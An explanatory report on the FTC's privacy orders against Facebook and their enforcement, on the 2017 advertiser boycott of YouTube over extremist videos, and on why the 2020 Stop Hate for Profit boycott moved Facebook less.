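The FTC first brought a case against Facebook in 2011. It alleged that Facebook had told users that apps would see only the information they needed to run, when apps could reach nearly all of users' personal information, and that it had made public friend lists that users had marked private. The company settled without paying a fine. The resulting order, which became final in August 2012, required it to describe its privacy practices truthfully, get users' consent before overriding their settings, run a privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years.

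According to the FTC (2019), Facebook began breaking the order within months. In May 2012 it had added a notice to its main privacy page saying that apps used by a person's friends could see that person's information. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed the notice but kept sharing the data. In April 2014 it announced that apps would no longer be able to collect data about users' friends, but separately told developers of existing apps that they could continue for another year. Rohit Chopra, one of the FTC's five commissioners, voted against the settlement and pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) that Aleksandr Kogan's personality quiz was one of those apps. Some favoured developers kept their access into 2018.

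The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception. In 2019 it could still ask a court to make the company refund customers or give up its profits, but the Supreme Court largely ended that option in 2021. When a company breaks an FTC order, the agency can ask the Justice Department to seek a penalty, which in 2019 could reach $42,530 per violation. Facebook therefore paid nothing when the FTC first caught it sharing friends' data behind misleading settings, but paid $5 billion the second time.

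The maximum penalty of $42,530 per violation gave the FTC enormous bargaining power but no formula for setting the fine. A $5 billion fine equals the maximum penalty for about 118,000 violations. Cambridge Analytica may have obtained data on more than 70 million Americans. If each person counted as one violation, the maximum fine would be about $3 trillion, which no court would impose. In setting a penalty, judges also consider the harm to the public, the company's good or bad faith, its gains, its ability to pay and the need to uphold the FTC's authority.

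The 2012 order allowed the FTC to punish Facebook for the violations but didn't prevent them. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy programme for the FTC while Kogan's app and others were collecting friends' data.

### From the first reports to the settlement

On 17 March 2018, the *Observer* and the *New York Times* published accounts of the data transfer that relied largely on Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. The FTC announced an investigation later that month. Zuckerberg testified before Senate and House committees in April. The hearings kept the scandal in the news but came too late to have prompted the investigation, and Congress had passed no general privacy law by the time the FTC settled.

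The investigation lasted 16 months and soon went beyond Cambridge Analytica, according to *FTC Announces Historic, Yet Insufficient, Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations* (Jackson, 2019). The FTC alleged that Facebook had collected phone numbers for a security feature and then used them for advertising. It also alleged that the company had misled tens of millions of users about facial recognition, which was on by default although Facebook's data policy suggested that users would have to turn it on. Facebook had also enforced its rules on developers unevenly. Chopra cited internal documents showing that apps could collect excessive data if their makers spent enough on Facebook advertising.

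The FTC announced the settlement on 24 July 2019. It also took action against Cambridge Analytica, its former chief executive Alexander Nix, and Kogan. Nix and Kogan accepted limits on how they could do business in future.

### What Facebook agreed to do

The new order also covered Instagram and WhatsApp. Most of it concerned how Facebook makes and records decisions about privacy. The table lists the order's main parts alongside Chopra's objections to them.

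| Part of the order | What Facebook must do | Chopra's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Board privacy committee | Independent directors oversee privacy, and only they can remove the compliance officers | They cannot veto a management decision |
| Certifications | Zuckerberg and the compliance officers certify compliance every quarter and every year, with personal penalties for false statements | They certify that staff followed procedures, whatever the effect on users |
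| Outside assessor | An assessor whom the FTC can remove tests the privacy programme every two years and reports to the committee every quarter | The order sets no standard for an effective programme |
| Product reviews | Staff write a privacy review before launching or changing any product | Facebook decides for itself how much risk is acceptable |

The order also barred Facebook from using phone numbers given for security to target advertisements. Facebook needed users' express consent for new uses of facial recognition, and it had to report within 30 days any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users.

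Chopra applied the order to Facebook's plan to combine Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. In his reading, the order would require Facebook to write down the risks of merging the services and how it meant to reduce them, but would let it go ahead without asking users or removing any of those risks. He compared this to ordering carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them.

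Chopra also doubted that the committee would be independent of Zuckerberg, who controlled nearly 60% of shareholder votes. By Chopra's account, removing a committee member mid-term required two-thirds of those votes, so Zuckerberg could not do it alone. But he had enough votes to decide who joined the board.

### Whether $5 billion was enough

The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. It was almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere in the world.

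Common Dreams (2019) reported that the FTC's three Republicans voted for the settlement and its two Democrats voted against it. The chairman, Joe Simons, said the order was meant to change Facebook's "entire privacy culture". *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019) argued that it protected users immediately and would deter other companies. The majority also worried about what a court would award at trial, and Chopra accepted that this was uncertain. In a 2024 filing, Meta (formerly Facebook) argued that the settlement had given the FTC relief it could not have won through litigation. This supports the majority's view, but Meta was resisting further restrictions, so it had reason to stress how much it had already conceded.

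Chopra objected mainly that Facebook had broken the earlier order because doing so was profitable, and that the settlement did not address the source of the profit. Targeted advertising works better with more personal data, and the settlement set no general limit on how much Facebook could collect. The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, also objected that the settlement put no real restrictions on how Facebook collected and used data. She would have taken the company to court, according to MIT Technology Review.

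Chopra thought Facebook had probably gained well over $5 billion from its violations. He noted that in 2012 the FTC fined Google $22.5 million for breaking an order, more than five times the $4 million the agency thought Google had gained. By the same ratio, $5 billion would be an adequate fine only if Facebook had gained less than about $900 million. Chopra criticised the majority for citing no estimate of Facebook's gains, but he published none himself, so neither side showed whether $5 billion was enough.

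Chopra's objection to the treatment of Facebook's executives is harder to answer. The settlement released Zuckerberg, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and other officers from liability, and it covered breaches of the 2012 order that the FTC had not yet discovered. Yet the majority cited no sworn testimony from Zuckerberg or any other executive. Chopra contrasted this treatment with the FTC's practice of charging the heads of small companies, as it did with Nix.

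Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked in mid-July, MIT Technology Review reported. Share prices respond to the difference between what happens and what investors expected, so the rise suggests that investors had feared something worse. It doesn't show that the fine did Facebook no harm.

### The FTC's attempt to tighten the order

A federal judge, Timothy Kelly, approved the settlement in April 2020, rejecting outside groups' complaints that it was too lenient. The five-page court order set out the $5 billion payment, with the detailed privacy duties attached as a separate document. Days later, the FTC adopted the attachment as its own order. This arrangement later made it unclear whether the court or the FTC controlled the privacy duties.

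In 2023, the FTC proposed to tighten the 2019 order. The outside assessor had found deficiencies in Facebook's compliance, which suggests that the new oversight worked better than the old assessments had. The FTC also said that errors in Facebook's products had broken a federal law on children's data. It wanted to bar the company from making money from minors' data, restrict its use of facial recognition and temporarily stop it from launching new features.

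Meta went to court instead of answering the FTC's proposal. In November 2023, Judge Kelly ruled that he had no power to intervene, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data*. Meta then filed a separate lawsuit arguing that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional, but a judge refused to halt the FTC's proceedings, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*.

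The legal dispute is over whether Meta agreed to let the FTC change the order later. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, observed in March 2024 that federal rules require every FTC settlement to allow for later changes, so Meta may have accepted that procedure by signing one. At a hearing recorded by the FTC (2024), Meta's lawyer replied that the company had expressly agreed to later changes in the 2012 order but not in the order that replaced it. In January 2025 the commissioners decided that they had the authority to change the order. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who became chairman that month, supported the decision, so by then the effort had backing from both parties.

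On 16 May 2025, the D.C. Circuit gave Meta a partial victory. Randolph (2025), writing for the court in *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, held that the attachment was part of Kelly's order because Kelly's 2020 opinion had treated the privacy duties as terms the court was imposing. Kelly therefore had authority over them after all. The appeals court sent the case back to him without deciding whether the FTC could change the terms.

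Meta renewed its request to stop the FTC, arguing that an agency cannot alter a federal court's final judgment (filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*). In April 2026 the government was opposing that request, and the case could end with a ban on using minors' data to target advertisements or train AI (Yuan and Swift 2026, *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening*). In late 2026, Meta's lawyer was still telling Kelly that only his court had jurisdiction (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). The restrictions are not in force more than three years after the FTC proposed them.

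Chopra had recommended this procedure in 2019 as an alternative to settling. Its slow progress since 2023 gives some support to the majority's worries about litigation. But in 2019 the FTC would have been changing the 2012 order. Facebook had expressly accepted later changes to that order, and no court had approved it, so the company could not have made its two main arguments against the 2023 proposal. Court approval of the 2019 settlement gave the privacy duties more force but may also have made them harder to tighten.

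State governments won new protections for minors while the FTC was still in court. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to children (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). It also promised to limit users under 18 to two hours a day on its apps and to lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m. The states obtained these terms through their own lawsuit, without using the FTC's order.

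### Other penalties and California's privacy law

Other regulators, users and shareholders also pursued Facebook over Cambridge Analytica. The largest award came more than eight years after the scandal broke.

| Brought by | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| UK data regulator | 2018 | £500,000 |
| FTC | 2019 | $5 billion |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 2019 | $100 million |
| Facebook users | 2022 | $725 million |
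| Shareholders | 2025 | $190 million |
| Six US states | 2026 | $459.2 million |
| New Mexico | 2026 | $25 billion, which Meta plans to appeal |

The British fine was the maximum under the law in force when the data was taken, and Facebook earned that much in about six minutes. The GDPR, which replaced that law, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, which would be about $1.6 billion based on Facebook's 2017 revenue.

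The SEC, which regulates what companies tell investors, acted against Facebook for failing to disclose the misuse of data. According to the Benton Institute's *The FTC Fines Facebook*, the SEC alleged that the company had compounded this failure by misleading reporters who asked about its investigation of Cambridge Analytica. Facebook neither admitted nor denied this. The shareholders sued the company's directors on Meta's behalf, so their settlement compensated Meta.

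New Mexico's case shows that a regulator can win a large penalty without an earlier order. In September 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its leaders about privacy and harmful content were misleading, and counted more than 43 million violations of state consumer law. That law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, even for a first offence. The judge calculated that more than $219 billion was justified but reduced the penalty to $25 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). That is about 12% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Fortune, 2026).

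Meta's shares still traded 2% higher after the announcement, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) noted. Investors may expect the company to win on appeal, where it plans to argue that the state never showed anyone was misled or harmed. The FTC's 2019 penalty was much smaller, but it was final.

The scandal also helped California pass a privacy law in June 2018. The law gives residents the right to see the data companies hold about them and to stop its sale, and its opening findings cite Cambridge Analytica as a reason people wanted more control. But Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had been collecting signatures for a public vote on a stricter version since before the scandal, and legislators passed the bill in return for his dropping the measure. Facebook had helped fund the opposition to Mactaggart's measure but stopped in April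 2018, during the scandal.

### Journalists, a whistleblower and users

Press coverage alone had not been enough to start a federal case. The *Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using data harvested from millions of Facebook users to help Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Facebook banned Kogan's app, but the FTC announced no investigation. In March 2018, Wylie came forward with documents and an insider's account. By then, another Cambridge Analytica client, Donald Trump, was president. Within two weeks, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Facebook. The comparison can't separate the effect of Wylie's evidence from that of the changed politics, but it suggests that together they mattered a great deal.

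There is less evidence that users' protests contributed. Chopra traced the investigation to the news reports and didn't mention #DeleteFacebook, and the FTC didn't mention it when announcing the settlement. The hashtag was trending when the investigation began, so it may have made the commissioners feel more strongly that the public expected them to act. But the news reports, Facebook's falling share price and its apparent violation of an earlier order already gave the FTC reasons to investigate, and it probably would have done so even if nobody had closed an account.

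Chopra used the users' reaction to support his argument that Facebook had profited from deceiving them. In a 2018 Pew survey, 74% of Facebook users said they had taken a break, changed their privacy settings or deleted the app in the past year. He cited this as evidence that many people would have shared less data had Facebook been honest with them, but it didn't persuade the majority to ask for more.

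In December 2009, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other advocacy groups filed a complaint asking the FTC to investigate changes to Facebook's privacy settings. The complaint, which few users had heard of, also helped bring about the 2012 order that Facebook was later fined $5 billion for violating.

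## How advertisers changed YouTube in 2017

In March 2017, more than 250 companies and public bodies stopped advertising with Google, YouTube's owner, after press reports that ads for household brands had run beside extremist YouTube videos. Google apologised within days and began giving advertisers more control over where their ads appeared. By early 2018, most of the advertisers were back, and YouTube was about to stop sharing ad revenue with its smallest channels.

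### How an ad ended up beside an extremist video

Companies that buy online ads through automated systems usually choose the kind of person they want to reach, not the page or video where the ad will appear. The Times (2017) described the process in the investigation that began the scandal. When someone opens a page, software sends their internet address and browsing history to an exchange, where advertising agencies bid to show that person an ad in an auction that ends almost instantly. A carmaker bids more for someone who has visited car websites, so its ads can appear whether that person is viewing a recipe or a hate site. Part of the money goes to the owner of the page. On YouTube, the person who posted the video received 55% and Google kept 45%.

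Automatic ad buying puts brand safety at risk. Brand safety is an advertiser's interest in keeping its ads away from content that would embarrass it. In early 2017, advertisers relied on blacklists of terms and sites to avoid. A blacklist blocks only what someone has added to it, and people were uploading more than 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute. An advertiser can instead run ads only on channels it has approved in advance, but then its ads reach fewer people and someone has to check the channels.

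On 9 February 2017, The Times reported that an ad for a Mercedes saloon had appeared on a video that showed the Islamic State flag and played a song praising jihad. An ad for the hospice charity Marie Curie ran on a video promoting Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group. Channels needed Google's approval to earn money from ads, so both Google's checks and the advertisers' blacklists had failed.

### How the withdrawal spread

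In February, the brands mostly promised to look into the problem. The mass withdrawal began five weeks later, when The Times reported that British government ads were running beside homophobic and antisemitic videos. By 17 March, the government had suspended its YouTube advertising, and the Guardian, Sainsbury's and Argos had withdrawn theirs, according to Fortune (2017). The advertising group Havas then pulled its British clients' ads from YouTube and from other websites where Google places ads (TechCentral), so a single decision removed many brands' ads.

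By 21 March, more than 250 organisations had withdrawn their advertising. Mostrous (2017), in *Global brands shun Google over row over extremist content*, valued their accounts at more than £50 million a year. That was only around 1% of Google's British revenue of $7.8 billion in 2016.

AT&T and Verizon, the American telecoms companies, joined the boycott on 22 March. BloombergQuint's *YouTube's Better-Than-TV Pitch Undermined by Offensive Video* (2017) reported that PepsiCo, Starbucks and Walmart followed two days later. Procter & Gamble (P&G), the biggest advertiser in the United States, also stopped advertising on YouTube that month.

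Some of these withdrawals were partial. General Motors kept advertising on YouTube's home page, while Walmart and Johnson & Johnson said they would still buy ads on a premium selection of popular channels, according to MarTech's *Timeline*. AT&T removed only its "non-search" ads (*AT&T, Verizon join Google ad boycott* (2017)). Google's search ads, which earned more than eight times as much as YouTube's that year, were largely unaffected.

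### What YouTube changed

Google made its first concessions on 21 March, the day before AT&T joined the boycott. In *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (2017), its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, apologised and promised new controls, more reviewers and a faster way to report misplaced ads. The company announced further changes over the next ten months.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2017 | Safer default settings, and simpler tools for excluding sites and channels from all of an advertiser's campaigns |
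| April 2017 | A plan to offer brand-safety tools from outside firms |
| 6 April 2017 | No ads on a channel until it has 10,000 lifetime views |
| June 2017 | No ads on videos with inflammatory religious or supremacist content, even if they break no rule |
| December 2017 | A goal of more than 10,000 people across Google working on content that might break its rules in 2018 |
| January 2018 | Channels need 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past 12 months to earn ad money |
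| 20 February 2018 | The new threshold applies to existing channels |

In January 2018, Google (2018) also promised that staff would check every channel in its premium selection. It had begun testing ad placement reports from an outside company, Integral Ad Science, and planned a similar trial with another, DoubleVerify.

The later measures probably had other causes besides the March boycott. British MPs had been pressing YouTube over extremist propaganda since 2016. By December 2017, YouTube also faced child-safety problems. Its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, discussed them in *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, where she also announced the staffing goal. The boycott's influence is clearest in the controls Google announced in March, which directly addressed the advertisers' complaint.

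YouTube has kept a threshold for earning ad money for years after the boycott. In 2026, it announced that new creators would need 8,000 hours of viewing to share in ad revenue from February 2027. It cited the platform's growth, not brand safety, as the reason for the increase.

### Why the pressure worked

Each advertiser wanted protection for its own ads and could keep them off YouTube until it was satisfied. The advertisers didn't need to agree on a common demand or wait for others to act, and they didn't form an industry alliance on the subject until 2019. Unlike most Facebook users, P&G also had an alternative, since it could still advertise toothpaste on television.

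Many advertisers already wanted more from Google than safer ad placement. At a conference in early 2017, P&G's chief brand officer, Marc Pritchard, had attacked digital advertising for fraud and poor measurement. According to Digiday's *The YouTube ad boycott concisely explained*, Google and Facebook had refused to let outside firms verify the content around ads, and marketers used the scandal to strengthen their bargaining position.

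Rival media companies had an interest in keeping the story going. Digiday pointed out that News Corp, which owns The Times, was launching a competing ad network at the time. This may help explain why newspapers pursued the subject so persistently, but it doesn't make the reports false, since Google apologised and took down some of the videos.

The timing increased the disruption cost to Google. YouTube was trying to win money that advertisers spent on television, and the scandal broke just before the American networks' annual sales season, when big brands sign long contracts. An advertiser that left YouTube then might have committed its budget elsewhere for months.

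The concession cost Google little. Google told advertisers that the channels left after the 2018 change accounted for more than 95% of YouTube's reach. YouTube (2018) told creators that 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the past year. Under the 55/45 split, a channel that earned $100 brought Google about $82. YouTube didn't say how many channels it was dropping, but losing a million channels of that size would have cost it at most $82 million a year, or about 1% of its 2017 ad revenue. Google could also recover some of that by showing many of the same ads on other videos. The extra checks also let Google market its premium selection, which cost advertisers more, as its most vetted content.

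Checking every video before publishing it would have cost YouTube far more. People were uploading 400 hours of video a minute, or 576,000 hours a day, which would have taken 72,000 reviewers eight hours each to watch. The advertisers who left Facebook in 2020 over hate speech across the whole site asked for something closer to this.

Google at first treated the placement of ads as a separate problem from the extremist videos themselves. Matt Brittin, its head in Europe, apologised to advertisers on 20 March but said the company had no plans to employ people to search for extremist videos, according to Mostrous. The Times had flagged six antisemitic videos the week before, and Google removed none of them within 24 hours. Enforcement later became tougher, and Wojcicki wrote in December that YouTube had removed more than 150,000 videos for violent extremism since June.

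### Forecasts, revenue and the advertisers' return

Analysts disagreed about how much Google would lose. The brokerage Nomura Instinet estimated that the boycott and the cost of fixing the problem could cut YouTube's annual revenue by up to 7.5%, or about $750 million (Ingram, 2017, *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million*). RBC Capital Markets expected a minimal effect. Investors were more alarmed, and the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by $26 billion in a week.

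Alphabet's revenue for April to June was $26 billion, up 21% from a year earlier, according to *Major Advertisers Pulled Their Ads From YouTube* (2017). YouTube's revenue could easily have fallen even as that total rose. Standard Media Index, which collects booking data from advertising agencies, found that spending on YouTube fell by about 26% that quarter from a year earlier, while spending on other digital video services rose by about 18%. The data covered about 70% of American agency spending and mostly counted ads that agencies booked directly, according to AdExchanger's *Standard Media Index*. Big brands evidently cut back, but the figures exclude other advertisers, whose spending may have offset the cuts.

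Alphabet first disclosed YouTube's ad revenue in its results for 2019. Revenue was $8.15 billion in 2017, $11.16 billion in 2018 and $15.15 billion in 2019, growing 37% in the year after the boycott and 36% in the next. Because the disclosed figures start in 2017, it is impossible to calculate how much growth slowed during the boycott. The 2017 figure was about $2 billion below the estimate behind Nomura's forecast, but the gap isn't evidence of lost sales, because Google kept the number secret and outsiders were guessing.

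In December 2017, a Google executive said most of the advertisers that had paused advertising had returned (Axios' *Google* (2017)). Business Insider cited data from the research firm MediaRadar showing that 82% of YouTube's 50 biggest advertisers in early 2017 were buying ads there again in early 2018. P&G stayed away for more than a year, while Verizon returned sooner. AT&T stayed away for about two years, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Says Its Platform Is Now 'Brand Safe'*.

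P&G returned to YouTube in April 2018 on much stricter terms. It had previously advertised on about 3 million channels, but would now use fewer than 10,000 and run ads only on videos it had reviewed (Star Tribune, *P&G ends its YouTube advertising boycott, but with a catch*, 2018). A week earlier, CNN had found ads from more than 300 companies and organisations on extremist channels, including ads for Mozilla on a Nazi channel (Murphy, Yurieff and Mezzofiore, *YouTube Ran Ads from Hundreds of Brands on Extremist Channels*, 2018). P&G returned despite these findings, on terms that made its own ads much safer but did not protect other companies' ads.

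The problem came back in February 2019, when Nestlé and Disney suspended their YouTube ads after reports that paedophiles were exploiting videos on which the ads appeared (Home Office (2019)). New advertisers could repeat the threat whenever reporters found another failure, so Google had a reason to keep the controls it introduced in 2017.

### What it cost the people who made videos

In *The algorithmic dance*, Kumar (2019) examined YouTube's new rules and spoke to creators affected by them. Advertisers could exclude whole categories of video, such as "tragedy and conflict" and "sensitive social issues", with a few clicks. The second category included news commentary and documentaries about wars, so serious reporting could lose income along with propaganda. YouTube also advised creators that videos about subjects such as terrorism or sexual abuse were generally unsuitable for ads, even without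 graphic images.

Software made most of the decisions about which videos could carry ads, and it often misclassified them. Nick Schade, who builds kayaks from thin strips of wood, found that a video lost its ads when he put the word "strip" in the title and regained them when he removed it. His channel was large enough to get an immediate human review. On channels with 10,000 subscribers or fewer, a video needed 1,000 views within a week before its maker could appeal.

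Jörg Sprave, who ran a channel about slingshots, told Kumar that makers of cooking videos and lullabies were earning many times what they had before. Sprave also published charts in which his own audience shrank whenever YouTube removed ads from a video and recovered when the ads returned. YouTube said its recommendation system had no data on whether a video carried ads, but that the same features of a video could affect both its ads and its recommendations. Kumar thought the timing was too exact for this to be true. YouTube could still be right, because a single warning label used by both systems would make ads and viewers disappear at the same time.

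Kumar's evidence comes largely from creators with a grievance, so it can't show how common these losses were. YouTube said the number of channels earning more than $100,000 a year rose by over 40% in 2017. Kumar worried that the thresholds would make newcomers work for much longer without pay, since most of YouTube's home-grown stars had started as amateurs.

Some creators turned to their fans for money. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube "Adpocalypse"*, a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW, studied Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. The economists followed more than 11,000 video makers there from August 2017 to August 2018, about 85% of whom linked to YouTube from their Patreon page. They compared how results changed for creators with and without a YouTube link after YouTube announced stricter rules in December 2017. If the two groups'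 results would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between the changes is the effect of YouTube's new policy.

| Outcome on Patreon | Estimate (log scale) | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|
| Paying subscribers | 0.12 | +13% |
| Earnings | 0.13 | +14% |
| Subscriber-only posts | 0.07 | +7% |
| Free posts | −0.02 | No clear change |
| Total toxicity of post titles | 0.09 | +9% |
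| Average toxicity of post titles | 0.01 | No clear change |

The gains brought in little money. Half of the creators who disclosed their earnings made $54 a month or less on Patreon, so a 14% gain would be worth less than $8 a month to them. Andres and colleagues had no data on YouTube income, so they couldn't say whether Patreon made up for what creators lost there. The size of the effect is also less certain because subscriber numbers seem to have started rising before December, perhaps because creators expected the rules. The sample excluded creators whose pages had disappeared by 2022, who may have fared worse.

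El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, whom Andres and colleagues also cite, found that creators who no longer qualified for ad money went on to make fewer and worse videos than creators who still qualified.

Toxicity on Patreon rose because creators with YouTube links were posting more. Software scored each post's title for abusive language, and the average title was no worse than before. Most of the extra material was visible only to paying subscribers, and advertisers had no reason to object because Patreon is funded by subscriptions.

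## Why the 2020 advertiser boycott moved Facebook less

In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest its handling of hate speech. That was about four times as many as had left Google in 2017, but Facebook's revenue rose 22% that quarter. The company made some of the changes its critics wanted and refused others, and in 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful posts.

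### What the campaign asked for

On 25 May 2020, police in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and Black Lives Matter protests spread across the United States. President Trump posted statements that many people read as support for violence against the protesters. Facebook treated the posts more leniently than other platforms did, and reporters later discovered that Zuckerberg had phoned Trump about them.

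A month after the murder, a coalition of civil rights groups launched Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign asking companies to buy no Facebook ads during July. Its organisers included the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP, Color of Change and Sleeping Giants, an online group that had persuaded advertisers to abandon the far-right site Breitbart (Hill, 2025, *Stop hate for profit*). The organisers had already tried talking to Facebook and failed to change its policies (Abril, 2020, *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago*).

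The campaign published nine demands, which Hill groups under accountability, decency and support for victims of hate and harassment. Most were about how Facebook wrote and enforced its rules on hate speech, especially about race. Advertisers could sign up even if their ads had never appeared beside a racist post, because the campaign objected to what Facebook allowed anyone to publish.

People at participating companies told Hill that much of the pressure to join came from their own employees, particularly at firms that had been slow to respond to the protests in May. Customers gave companies less reason to join. In a Morning Consult survey reported in eMarketer's *Despite media attention, this summer's Facebook ad boycott*, about three in ten American adults said they would think better of a company that joined, while 41% said it would make no difference. An advertising executive told eMarketer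 that brands that kept buying Facebook ads had feared a backlash that never came.

### What the July pause cost Facebook

Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers, according to the NZ Herald, so the roughly 1,000 that publicly joined the boycott were about one in 9,000. Many of the rest were small businesses that relied on Facebook to find customers. The 100 biggest advertisers supplied 16% of Facebook's $18.7 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2020, or about $1 billion a month. Finance chief David Wehner told investors that that share had fallen over the previous year, according to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue*.

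Pathmatics, a firm that tracks online advertising, estimated that Facebook's top 100 advertisers spent $221.4 million on the platform from 1 to 29 July 2020, 12% less than the $251.4 million spent by the top 100 a year earlier. Nine of the 100 had formally joined the boycott, and they cut their spending from $26.2 million to $507,500. Others, including P&G, Samsung and Walmart, cut back sharply without joining.

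Facebook's own figures imply that these companies spent about $1 billion a month, so the Pathmatics estimate can't cover all of their spending. The true loss was probably larger than $30 million. The table compares three possible losses with Facebook's average monthly revenue in the third quarter, about $7.2 billion.

| What happened to the top 100's spending in July | Revenue lost | Share of monthly revenue |
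|---|---|---|
| It fell by the amount Pathmatics estimated | $30 million | 0.4% |
| All of it fell by 12% | About $120 million | 1.7% |
| All 100 companies left | About $1 billion | 14% |

Even if all 100 had left for the whole month and nobody had bought the empty ad space, Facebook's revenue for the quarter would have been about 16% higher than a year earlier. eMarketer noted that in practice the departures probably made room for new or smaller advertisers.

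Hill cites a much larger figure, valuing the 200 "major corporations" in the boycott at about $7 billion to Facebook, an average of $35 million each. That seems implausibly high if it refers to their Facebook spending, since the top 100 advertisers together spent only about $12 billion a year and few of them had joined.

Facebook's growth figures are consistent with a somewhat bigger effect. Ad revenue grew by 10% in the first three weeks of July, barely slower than the 11% of the second quarter, when the pandemic was already holding advertisers back. Growth reached 22% over the full third quarter, so revenue must have grown by roughly 28% in August and September. The boycott may therefore have hidden part of a recovery that had begun by July. But it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between July and the next two months. To do so, it would have had to cost Facebook about $1 billion,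 as much as the top 100 advertisers usually spent in a month, and most of them were still buying ads. Facebook's vice president of finance, Susan Li, credited the growth to small and medium-sized businesses, which had moved more of their sales online during the pandemic.

Most of the boycotters soon came back. The advertising agency Tinuiti found that about a quarter of its clients on Facebook paused their ads for all of July, and roughly three-quarters of those returned in August. At DEG, an agency in Kansas, 60% of clients joined the boycott, and four in five of those planned to return the next month. More than a third of DEG clients' digital spending went to Facebook and Instagram, and many of the clients felt they couldn't afford to stay away during a recession.

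A few large companies kept up the boycott. Verizon, Clorox, Coca-Cola, HP and Lego were in their fifth month away when Abril wrote in November, though Lego still paid Facebook for ads on Instagram. Microsoft, Facebook's third-largest advertiser in 2019, cut its spending from an average of $5.1 million a month to almost nothing.

### What Facebook changed

Some of Facebook's changes began before the July pause. On 26 June, while companies were still signing up, Facebook reversed its position and said it would label harmful posts by politicians. Other changes took months. The table compares the main changes Hill describes with the campaign's three themes.

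| Theme | What Facebook did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Published a civil rights audit, created a senior civil rights post, promised an independent audit and set up a team to study bias in its algorithms | Outside control over its rules |
| Decency | Removed groups linked to the extremist Boogaloo movement, labelled contentious posts and banned Holocaust denial | A way to stop labelled posts from spreading |
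| Support for victims | Said it would remove posts that encouraged harassment | Direct help for people under attack |

Facebook had started the civil rights audit in 2018, so the boycott can't have caused it, though the bad publicity may have made the audit's unflattering findings harder to ignore. The new civil rights role is easier to link to the campaign, because Facebook agreed to it during the boycott, but the audit had also been examining how the company handled civil rights. The ban on Holocaust denial came in the autumn, after most advertisers had returned and shortly before a presidential election, when Facebook was under pressure from many sources.

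Zuckerberg insisted that the boycott would not change Facebook's policies. He told employees that the advertisers would be back "soon enough" and dismissed the campaign as "a threat to a small percent of our revenue". This was partly bravado, since Facebook did change several policies that year. But he was right that the advertisers would return, which was easy to predict because the organisers had announced when the pause would end.

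Some of the demands were much harder for Facebook to meet than others. Hiring a civil rights executive required a salary and a small staff. Removing more of Trump's posts could have started a fight with the president and his supporters, and Zuckerberg had spent the first part of the year championing free speech on the site. Facebook readily made concessions on staff and audits, but it mostly responded to the demands about political speech by labeling posts and leaving them up.

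The company, by then called Meta, undid part of this in January 2025. It ended its American fact-checking programme and allowed harsher posts about groups such as immigrants and transgender people. It also replaced the term "hate speech" with "hateful conduct", as Techdirt reported. Monika Bickert, Meta's vice president of content policy, said the company still wanted to remove content that made people less safe, without restricting discussion of the news too much.

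Meta kept its ban on Holocaust denial when it rewrote its rules. The ban was narrow, few people defended what it prohibited, and Meta lost little by keeping it. The broader demand for stricter rules and tougher enforcement against hate fared much worse. No court order or contract bound Meta to the 2020 changes, and by 2025 many advertisers had lost interest in making such demands. Hill notes that the tools platforms offer individual advertisers had remained in place. A company that dislikes the new rules can still use them to keep its ads away from some posts, but the tools don't help the people those posts attack.

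### Why advertisers had more influence over YouTube

In 2017 YouTube was trying to attract television advertisers' money, so it badly needed the kind of company that was pulling its ads. Facebook, by contrast, had grown by selling cheap, targeted ads to millions of small firms. There seems to be no public figure for the share of YouTube's revenue that came from its top 100 advertisers, so it is impossible to say how much more YouTube depended on them than Facebook did on its own.

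| | YouTube, 2017 | Facebook, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who left | More than 250 companies and public bodies, including P&G | More than 1,000 companies, mostly small spenders |
| For how long | Until each was satisfied | One month, longer for a few |
| Main demand | Keep our ads away from extremist videos | Change what Facebook lets people post |
| Industry standards | No joint body with the platforms | A joint body that Facebook had already joined |

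Stop Hate for Profit asked advertisers to pause for a single month, so Facebook knew roughly when its losses would end, whereas Google couldn't know in 2017 when P&G would return. The organisers later called July a "warning shot". The short pause let Facebook wait, but an open-ended boycott would probably have attracted fewer companies, especially in a recession.

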